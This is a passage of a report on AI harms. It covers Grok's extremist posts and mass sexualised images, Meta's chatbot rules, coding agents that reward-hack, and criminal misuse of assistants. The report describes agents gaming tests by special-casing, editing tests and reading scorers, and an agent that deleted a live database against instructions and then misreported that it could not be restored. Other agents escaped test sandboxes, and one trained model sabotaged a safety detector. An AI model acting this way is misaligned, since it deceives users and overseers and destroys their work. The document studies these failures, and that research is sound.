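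The company froze the account on the evening of 8 July, although people could still talk to Grok privately. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, xAI then removed the old code and restructured the surrounding system. Maginative, a technology news site, reports that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, received a complaint about offensive remarks on Polish politicians, and on 19 September it questioned X about the antisemitic posts.

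The prompt triggered Grok's posts but probably doesn't explain how extreme they became. Given the same prompt, a model trained more firmly against praising Hitler would have been more likely to answer an antisemitic thread bluntly and informally without joining in. xAI's explanation covers only the prompt, which the company could fix by deleting text.

### Meta's content standards

In August 2025 Reuters published a review of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. Staff and contractors used it to decide what behaviour was acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The document said it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to a letter to Meta from the US senator Ed Markey. The Decoder (2025) reports that the permitted examples included praise for an eight-year-old's body. The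 standards also allowed chatbots to generate false medical information and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, according to the Reuters text carried by Global News.

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, which Meta confirmed was authentic. The company removed the passages on flirtation and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them, and said including them had been an error. It later limited what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers.

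Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor quoted in Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025), was puzzled that Meta would let its chatbots generate some of this material. She pointed out that producing troubling content is different from allowing a user to post it. This distinction may help explain how the rules passed review. A social network's moderators decide what to remove from other people's speech, and they tolerate much unpleasant material that falls short of a fixed line. Reviewers who judged chatbot replies the same way would have asked whether a reply was bad enough to forbid, even though Meta was producing it.

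The document is strong evidence of what Meta's staff were willing to accept, but it does not show how often chatbots did what it allowed, or with how many children.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok in large numbers to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually. Grok posted the results publicly. The requests surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared an image Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

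Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, published first with *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported an analysis by researcher Genevieve Oh. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had once sued, produced the largest estimate.

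| Analysis | Images examined | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% contained people in minimal attire; 2% depicted people who appeared to be 18 or younger |
| Genevieve Oh | Images posted by Grok's account in 24 hours | 5 to 6 January | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or nudifying |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
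| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million; 101 showed children, or about 23,000 |

The estimates are roughly similar in scale. Oh's rate comes to about 160,000 images a day, Conger and colleagues' to 200,000, and the Center's to about 270,000. The Center's figure is higher partly because it also counted men and children and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Two of the four teams relied on AI models to classify images, and the Center also had AI assistance. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the Center did not look at users' requests, so its figure includes both altered photographs of real people and characters that Grok invented. All four analyses count images, so none shows how many people were victims.

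The figure for children needs the most care because it extrapolates from 101 images. Random sampling alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and errors in judging age from a generated picture could widen it considerably. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes the total as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but the Center's estimate is not a minimum, and its definition is broader than many legal ones. Even at the lower end of the range, Grok would have produced more than 1,700 sexualised images of children a day.

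On 8 January X began allowing only paying users to create images through Grok's account. About a week later it announced that nobody could use the account to show real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not cover Grok's own app or website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that sexualised deepfakes of famous women were still on the platform.

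Within days, these restrictions changed what users could get from Grok, so xAI could have imposed them earlier. Instead, the company had chosen permissive rules and had marketed a "spicy" mode for generating images and video since 2025. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of that year. In January 2026 Ars Technica found that xAI, in its published instructions, told Grok to assume good intent and that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. X says it has zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

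### What regulators have done about the images

The governments of Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines responded fastest, each blocking Grok in January 2026 and restoring access within about three weeks. Malaysia and the Philippines restored it after X or xAI had promised or made changes.

Formal investigations have taken much longer. Canada's privacy commissioner began one in January, and *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported his findings in June. He found that the companies had launched the tool without sufficient protections or an adequate assessment of the risks (Junet, 2026, *Grok, X et xAI épinglés au Canada pour des deepfakes sexualisés*).

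Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it had not yet issued even provisional findings. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom's powers under the Online Safety Act cover X but not images that the separate Grok service generates for a user in private.

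The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal case on 26 January that was still unresolved in early December. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X could leave Grok out because it decided what its reports should cover. Vergnolle argues that the Commission should rule that platforms cannot exclude services built into them.

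The EU has had a more direct rule since 2 December 2026, when the AI Act's ban on "nudification" systems took effect. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes the ban as covering systems sold for the purpose of making non-consensual sexual images and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent them. The second part matters most for Grok because it is a general assistant. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are a better answer than enforcing the existing ones. The ban has an advantage over a duty to assess risk, because a company cannot avoid it by leaving a product out of a report, but it is too recent to have been tested.

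Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI, on 23 November 2026. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) quotes Virginia's claim that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature", part of a business plan to win users for a lagging product.

### Review and version control

When a written rule causes harm, people can find the text, date it and delete it. xAI identified three passages within days, whereas OpenAI has not described a comparable test of the training changes behind the sycophantic GPT-4o. Because the cause is easy to find, the harm is also easy to prevent, but the right precaution depends on how the rule came into use.

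Access controls would have stopped the May 2025 edit. A brief automated test would have too, because Grok was bringing up South Africa in answers to ordinary questions. The July failure was harder to catch because it depended on the thread Grok was replying to. If a new prompt produced an extremist reply in one of every thousand hostile threads, for example, a developer who tested 3,000 such threads would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one extremist reply. An automated test of that size is quick and inexpensive, but someone has to think of including hostile threads.

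Version control, which records every change to a file and who made it, would help a developer notice that old instructions had returned. It has to cover the complete text that reaches the model, because developers often assemble a prompt from several files and pieces of code, and a reviewer could approve each piece without seeing the whole prompt.

Internal review did not prevent the Meta case, because the reviewers approved the rule. It also can't do much about a policy that a company's leaders want, which is what the states allege happened with Grok's images. In such cases, a useful check has to come from outside the company.

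### Publishing prompts and behaviour rules

xAI has published Grok's prompts on GitHub since May 2025. Anthropic has published the main system prompts for its Claude apps since 2024, along with a constitution that sets out the values it wants Claude to have. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024. These documents differ in kind, because a system prompt is text the model actually receives, while the Model Spec and the constitution describe behaviour that the developer hopes to produce, mostly through training.

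Publishing these instructions has helped outsiders explain failures more than it has prevented them. In July 2025, reporters found a new line in Grok's public prompt that encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and xAI deleted it as Grok's antisemitic posts spread. After investigating, the company blamed old instructions that other code had reintroduced. The permissive instructions about young-looking people were also public before the flood of images in January 2026 but drew wide attention only afterwards.

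A model's prompt does not account for all of its behaviour. Also in July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions, although its prompt contained no such instruction. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic. DiResta warned that xAI's plan to publish prompts could be "transparency theater" that would end once it embarrassed Musk. She also wanted companies to disclose when they had adjusted a model in response to news, a regulator or an executive, and to keep audit trails of its outputs. Such disclosures would have given outsiders more information about the May change, whose wording xAI withheld.

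The Meta case is the best evidence for publishing detailed rules. Meta's own specialists had approved the passages on children, but the company withdrew them after a single news organisation asked about them. Willison called such documents some of the best available guides to how assistants can be expected to behave, and wished developers were more open about them.

OpenAI has since moved towards broader principles. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It kept firm boundaries but dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Grok's July 2025 posts give this argument some support, since Grok applied stylistic advice in threads where it should have set that advice aside.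 However, outsiders will find broad values harder to check. Anyone who read Meta's rule on children could see that it was wrong, but few people would object to "care", and outsiders would have to test the model to learn how OpenAI applies it.

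## Coding agents that cheat on tests or damage users' work

Coding agents are AI assistants that write, run and edit software for a user. Developers don't instruct them to cheat, but since early 2025 researchers have repeatedly caught them making tests pass without doing the work. This is called reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Over the same period, users have also lost files and databases to agents that went beyond their instructions.

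Suppose a user gives an agent three tests and asks it to write a function that finds the median of a list of numbers. The agent writes a function that returns the expected answer for each of the three lists in the tests and 0 for any other list.

| List | Correct median | The function's answer | In the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 4, 8 | 6 | 6 | Yes |
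| 9, 7, 8 | 8 | 0 | No |
| 10, 20 | 15 | 0 | No |

The function passes every test but is wrong for almost every other list. Programmers call this special-casing. The agent could accurately report that all tests pass, so the user might not discover the problem until the software produces wrong results.

### How training rewards cheating

Developers train coding models on many programming tasks and use automatic tests as the reward signal, because running tests costs far less than having people read the code. Like the approval-based signals that produce sycophancy, test results are only a proxy for what the developer wants. A model that passes by writing code that handles only the tested cases gets the same reward as one that solves the problem.

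A simplified example shows how quickly this can take hold. Suppose a developer repeatedly trains a model on its own passing attempts at a hard task. At first the model special-cases in 1% of its attempts. Those attempts always pass, while only 10% of honest attempts do. Out of 1,000 attempts, 10 cheating ones and 99 honest ones pass, so cheating makes up 9% of the training data. If each new version cheats at the rate found in its training data, that share rises to 50% in the second round and 91% in the third. On an easy task, where 90% of honest attempts pass, three rounds would raise cheating only from 1% to 1.4%.

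These numbers are invented, and a real model's honest attempts would also improve during training, which would slow the rise. But the example fits a finding from one benchmark. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that models that do not cheat on standard tasks may start cheating again on harder versions. It also describes a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, which found that when human instructions conflicted with the grading program, OpenAI's o3 model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on.

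Outside training, an agent gets no reward for passing a user's tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the same is true of its own evaluations. When a model cheats in these settings, it probably learned the habit on similar training tasks.

### Measurements of cheating

Reward hacking is older than language models. In an early example that Rogero retells, a program learning a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. Unlike that program, a modern language model can usually describe what the user wants, yet it can still act against it.

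When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it disclosed that the model sometimes wrote code tailored to pass specific tests, typically after several failed attempts at a general solution. METR then found more elaborate cheating by o3. In one task, o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its code instead searched the running software for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned that. The code also disabled part of the timing, so the program appeared to run almost instantly.

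METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 eventually cheated in every run of one of those tasks. METR suggests the rate was higher because o3 could read the whole scoring program in RE-Bench, although those tasks were also harder. When METR showed o3 one of its own cheating plans and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, the model answered "no" every time.

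Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference in a test by METR, which ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original wording, 80% when told not to cheat, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 70% when told that the work would help scientists fight Alzheimer's disease and asked not to take shortcuts. With only 20 runs per prompt, the differences could be due to chance. METR also had people attempt its tasks for pay that depended on their scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

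METR had to judge by hand whether a clever solution was legitimate. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided that problem by making honest success impossible. The researchers took coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. One altered test required an answer of 3 where the instructions implied 2. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions, so any agent that passed must have cheated.

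GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the larger software tasks with one altered test, but on 2.9% of short, self-contained problems altered in the same way. Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests, although the researchers had told them not to. OpenAI's models also special-cased test inputs, wrote functions that changed their answers according to how often the tests had called them, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

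An agent facing an impossible task may cheat because it has no acceptable way to stop. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag the task for a human and quit, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of larger tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less. Most real tasks can be solved without cheating, so these rates probably overstate how often the models would cheat in ordinary work.

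On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 newer models. It measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows nine of the models, with some rates taken from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
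|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the likely range for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The tracker's rates are not comparable with those from ImpossibleBench or METR, which use different tasks.

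Studies also disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites a report by Cursor, a maker of coding tools, which found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern, except in the newer Claude models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. In June 2026 METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had run on the same software tasks, yet five months later GPT-6.2 Sol was near the top of Gray Swan's ranking. The most likely explanation is that the cheating rate depends more on how a developer trained a particular model than on how capable the model is.

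### From cheating to other misbehaviour

In November 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards, then trained it on real programming environments that Anthropic uses. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also developed behaviours it had not been trained to show. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with imagined criminals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misaligned behaviour.

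Further training on human ratings only partly repaired the model. It behaved well in ordinary conversation but remained misaligned on programming tasks, so a developer who checked it only by chatting would have missed the problem.

Anthropic's more successful remedy was to change the instructions the model received during training. Prompts that strictly forbade reward hacking led to more misalignment, while prompts that explicitly allowed it greatly reduced the spread. Researchers call allowing it in this way inoculation prompting. The usual explanation is that a model learns to be a rule-breaker when it cheats against instructions, but not when it cheats with permission. Rogero notes that the effect is still poorly understood. The method reduces the spread of misalignment but leaves the cheating itself in place. Anthropic uses it in training Claude as a backstop for hacks the company fails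 to detect.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3, a model with public weights. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and hinted at ways to cheat. By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did so in nearly every attempt. They then tested these models on tasks unrelated to coding. In one, the model works as an assistant at a trading firm and can gain influence by inventing a legal violation by a human colleague. On a combined misalignment score, where higher is worse, the five training runs without a remedy finished between 0.25 and 0.36.

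Adding "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" or similar wording to the training prompt brought the score close to that of models that never learned to hack. But Jose and Stastny also mention another replication, on different models, that found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

They tested whether a developer could build the same permission into the model beforehand by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than before, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55. The model's stated opinion of reward hacking was therefore a poor predictor of how learning to hack would change it.

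Anthropic's follow-up in August 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, used a larger model and 80 of the company's own training environments that it knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its reward, but the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue rewards beyond the task in hand. This misbehaviour was narrower than in the 2025 result, which suggests that the kinds of misbehaviour that develop from reward hacking depend on the details of training. The findings point to a practical risk that an agent will do a great deal of harm to finish its task.

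Cheating can also spread between agents without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents that shared a record of their work. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's submission. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Rejecting the cheat was weak protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. On new problems, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

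### Damage to users' work

Coding agents can also run commands, so a bad decision may destroy users' work. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's agent, which creates software from users' descriptions. Although he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate live databases from the ones its agents use for development.

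Nobody has shown that reward hacking caused this deletion. An agent can destroy data because it misread the situation, took a broad instruction too far, or tried to clear an obstacle. The motive matches reward hacking only if destroying the data helps the agent pass some check. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario of that kind, in which an agent asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The agent reached the stated goal and finished without filing a report.

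Comparable incidents continued in 2026. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* publishes 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents that users posted on GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong, most of which are sites popular with programmers. A language model assigned each report to one or more categories and rated the damage.

| Category or rating | Reports | Share |
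|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 1,566 | 43.4% |
| Destructive actions | 622 | 17.2% |
| Unauthorised access | 237 | 6.6% |
| Reward hacking | 217 | 6.0% |
| Tampering with tests | 45 | 1.2% |
| Damage rated negligible | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Damage rated severe (irreversible or critical) | 121 | 3.4% |

The project's essay of the same name, *Your AIs don't do what you want*, calls the collection "over three thousand examples of reward hacking", but the project's classifier labeled only 217 of them as reward hacking. The most common label was overeagerness, which covers agents that do more than the user asked. The reports are unverified, and without the total number of sessions they can't show how often agents cause damage.

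Transluce, a research organisation, examined transcripts of real coding sessions. These are better evidence of how often such behaviour occurs because they include sessions nobody complained about. According to Rogero, Transluce looked for agents that misrepresented their success or weakened the review of their work, found high rates of both, and judged nearly 2% of the transcripts flagrant or highly consequential. If that rate held, a programmer who ran ten sessions a day would have about one such session a week.

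The essay puts the worst losses in its collection at thousands of dollars and argues that they are small only because people still give agents small jobs. That seems right but incomplete, because what an agent can access matters just as much. An agent without access to a live database can't delete one, however large its task.

### Events during testing

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened while developers or evaluators were testing models. Evaluators often remove safeguards and ask the model to attack computer systems, so these incidents show what a model will do under those conditions but provide little evidence of how often a customer's agent will misbehave.

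The breach of Hugging Face, which led up to OpenAI's two-week training pause, began in a test of this kind. According to Faisal, OpenAI's agents left the closed environment meant to contain them during a cybersecurity benchmark in July, and were looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. The breach harmed Hugging Face even though no user had asked an agent to do anything.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar events on a smaller scale. In three incidents, Claude models running without cyber safeguards reached real computer systems because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. In a fourth, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately let it access for a test. Anthropic later acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed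 misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that uses the design of ImpossibleBench and has no solution within the permitted scope.

UK AISI also measured how often models cheat in its cybersecurity tests. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited, and it did not prompt any model to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives rates for five models. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview least often (7.8%). The models searched the internet for existing solutions or attacked systems other than the target. The institute detected cheating with an automated monitor that can miss cases, so the true rates may be higher.

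### Why capability thresholds miss this

Capability thresholds do not cover how likely a coding agent is to take shortcuts or what those shortcuts damage, although the harm depends on both.

Zhong and colleagues produced the clearest evidence that a model's propensity to cheat can change while its capability stays the same. They gave GPT-5 the same short impossible problems under four sets of instructions. The loosest asked it to implement the function and pass all the tests without editing them, and the strictest told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. Cheating ranged from 92% to 1%, while performance on the original, solvable problems did not differ significantly. A test of GPT-5's coding ability would therefore not have distinguished a version that almost always cheated on these problems from one that almost never did. Instructions had less effect in other cases. Under the strictest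 wording, o3 still cheated 33% of the time, and on larger software tasks a similar change reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

Small differences in how often models misbehave become large when many people use them. Two equally able agents would fall on the same side of any capability threshold. But if each completed a million tasks a day, and one cheated in 0.8% of them and the other in 8%, the first would cheat 8,000 times a day and the second 80,000.

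Capability still affects the size of the harm. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that the consequences could grow even if models cheat no more often, because more capable models may find methods that do more damage when they work. A capability test can reveal this added danger if the developer also knows how often the model cheats.

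Cheating can also distort capability tests. Rogero cites an audit in which Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a software benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Counting such runs as successes overestimates the tested model's skill, but counting them as failures may underestimate it, since the model might have solved the task honestly. For this reason, METR did not consider its results for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measure of that model's capabilities.

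Two of the frameworks' categories come close to covering reward hacking. The first is AI self-improvement, because automated research consists largely of coding. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses self-improvement under "Capabilities on Tracked Categories", alongside biology and cybersecurity. The assessment measures whether a model could do a research engineer's work, so a model that could do it but often faked its results would still count as capable. METR warns that cheating could hold back automated safety research more than capabilities research, because capabilities research usually has clear scores and safety research often does not.

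The second is loss of control, one of the four categories in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Gray Swan also classifies its reward-hacking test under loss of control, among catastrophic risks. But OpenAI defines its tiers for this category by capability and does not specify an acceptable rate of cheating.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings comes closest to covering propensity. To practice for obligations it might face under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company assessed the models it had deployed by the summer of 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned autonomous actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. Reaching such a conclusion requires considering what a model is inclined to do as well as what it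 can do. But the assessment covered only catastrophes, so its result would not have changed if an agent had deleted one customer's database or special-cased the tests in thousands of ordinary projects.

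## Criminal use that stays below the thresholds

An assistant used by a criminal may do just what its user asks and harm someone else, whereas a coding agent that deletes a database usually acts against its user's wishes. Developers wrote their safety frameworks partly with malicious users in mind, but the misuse they test for is much rarer and larger in scale than fraud, extortion or a single shooting.

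### Uplift and ordinary crime

The frameworks measure misuse by how much uplift an assistant gives towards a catastrophe that used to be out of someone's reach, such as a biological weapon or a large-scale cyberattack. People extorted companies and ran romance scams long before ChatGPT, and any one message that an assistant drafts for them adds little to what they could have written alone, but the assistant lowers the cost of each message. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one target in 500 falls for a scam and loses $1,000, so each target is worth $2 to the scammer. If writing to each target takes $3 of somebody's time, the scam loses money and nobody runs it. If an assistant cuts that cost to 10 cents, writing to 100,000 people costs $10,000 and brings in $200,000 from 200 victims. A test of whether the assistant writes better scam messages than a person does might still find no uplift.

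### Crime in developers' threat reports

Anthropic and OpenAI publish threat reports about misuse that they have detected and stopped. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in a month. The victims included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless they paid. Claude carried out much of the intrusion, helped decide which data to take, analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and were occasionally higher. The criminal had falsely told the agent that the work was authorised security testing.

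If 17 victims had each paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million. Nearly 12,000 campaigns of that size would add up to $100 billion, which is still below the severity floor in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The cost of repairing systems and the exposure of patients' records would add to the damage, but would not make it thousands of times larger.

Anthropic began developing a classifier for this kind of activity only after banning the accounts, which suggests that its earlier filters did not specifically target it. In another case, North Korean operatives were using Claude to fraudulently get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, to earn money for the country's weapons programmes. Anthropic first found many of the accounts through public reporting on the scheme, and then found more through information that other organisations shared privately.

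The operatives' use of Claude would have been hard to recognise as criminal from the conversations alone. About 61% of it was building the visible parts of websites and applications, and 26% was general programming, much like the work of an honest employee. Anthropic concluded the operatives appeared unable to perform basic technical tasks or communicate professionally without AI. The money may have helped pay for weapons, but the frameworks test whether a model gives technical help with making weapons.

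The same report describes people who used AI to build ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and sold it to other criminals. Anthropic wrote that people with few technical skills could now develop such software, which used to take years of training. AI greatly increased what those individuals could do, but criminals could already buy ransomware from one another, so the wider effect was to add more sellers. Another case involved a romance-scam bot that ran on AI models.

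By the following year, criminals were working faster and on a larger scale. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users. Anthropic's investigators measured uplift by speed, scale and depth, a broader test than the frameworks use. One criminal, whom Anthropic suspected of links to the ShinyHunters extortion group, collected login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another breach, attackers took hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment-card records.

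Anthropic notes that criminals stole and resold data in this way before AI, and says that AI has increased the scale and severity. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse it reported involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The criminals used its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. One attacker worked for about three weeks with an access key stolen from a victim, so the activity would have appeared to the AI provider to come from a legitimate customer.

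Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity. It identified them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, about 560, had used AI to write malware and other attack tools. Nobody knows how many such accounts Anthropic missed, and the company says that the cases it describes in detail are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. Its reports therefore show what criminals do with an assistant, but they can't show how much crime assistants have added.

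Investigators may also learn of an operation from the text a user asks an assistant to edit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, which gave OpenAI evidence of a much larger effort.

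### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a case much closer to what the frameworks cover. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes attackers who used Claude Code to spy on organisations. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Claude automated 80–90% of the intrusion work against about 30 targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence". Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers breached a small number of the targets.

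Cybersecurity was a tracked category at OpenAI, but Claude came under Anthropic's rules. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force that autumn set capability thresholds for weapons and automated AI research. It named cyber operations only as a capability to investigate and test, with no threshold for the campaign to cross and no required safeguards. Anthropic had placed stricter protections on its most capable model in May 2025 because of the risk from weapons, not hacking. The company stopped the attackers under its ordinary rules against misuse.

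It is less clear whether Claude would have reached OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity. One sign of reaching it is being able to automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and 80–90% automation across 30 organisations comes close. But people did the rest of the work, and most of the attempts seem to have failed. The attackers were also a state group that presumably had skilled staff, so the campaign was weak evidence of what less expert users could achieve.

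Anthropic's 2026 report provides some of that missing evidence. Anthropic found that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and that free software now reproduces much of it.

### Violence discussed with an assistant

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old US Army soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, shooting himself just before the explosion. Seven people had minor injuries. MPR News' *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025) reports that police found he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. The sheriff said it was the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI told ABC News (2025) that ChatGPT had given information already publicly available on the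 internet, along with warnings against illegal activity.

Police established that he used the assistant, but not that he needed it. When they made their announcement, they were still unsure exactly what had set off the explosion.

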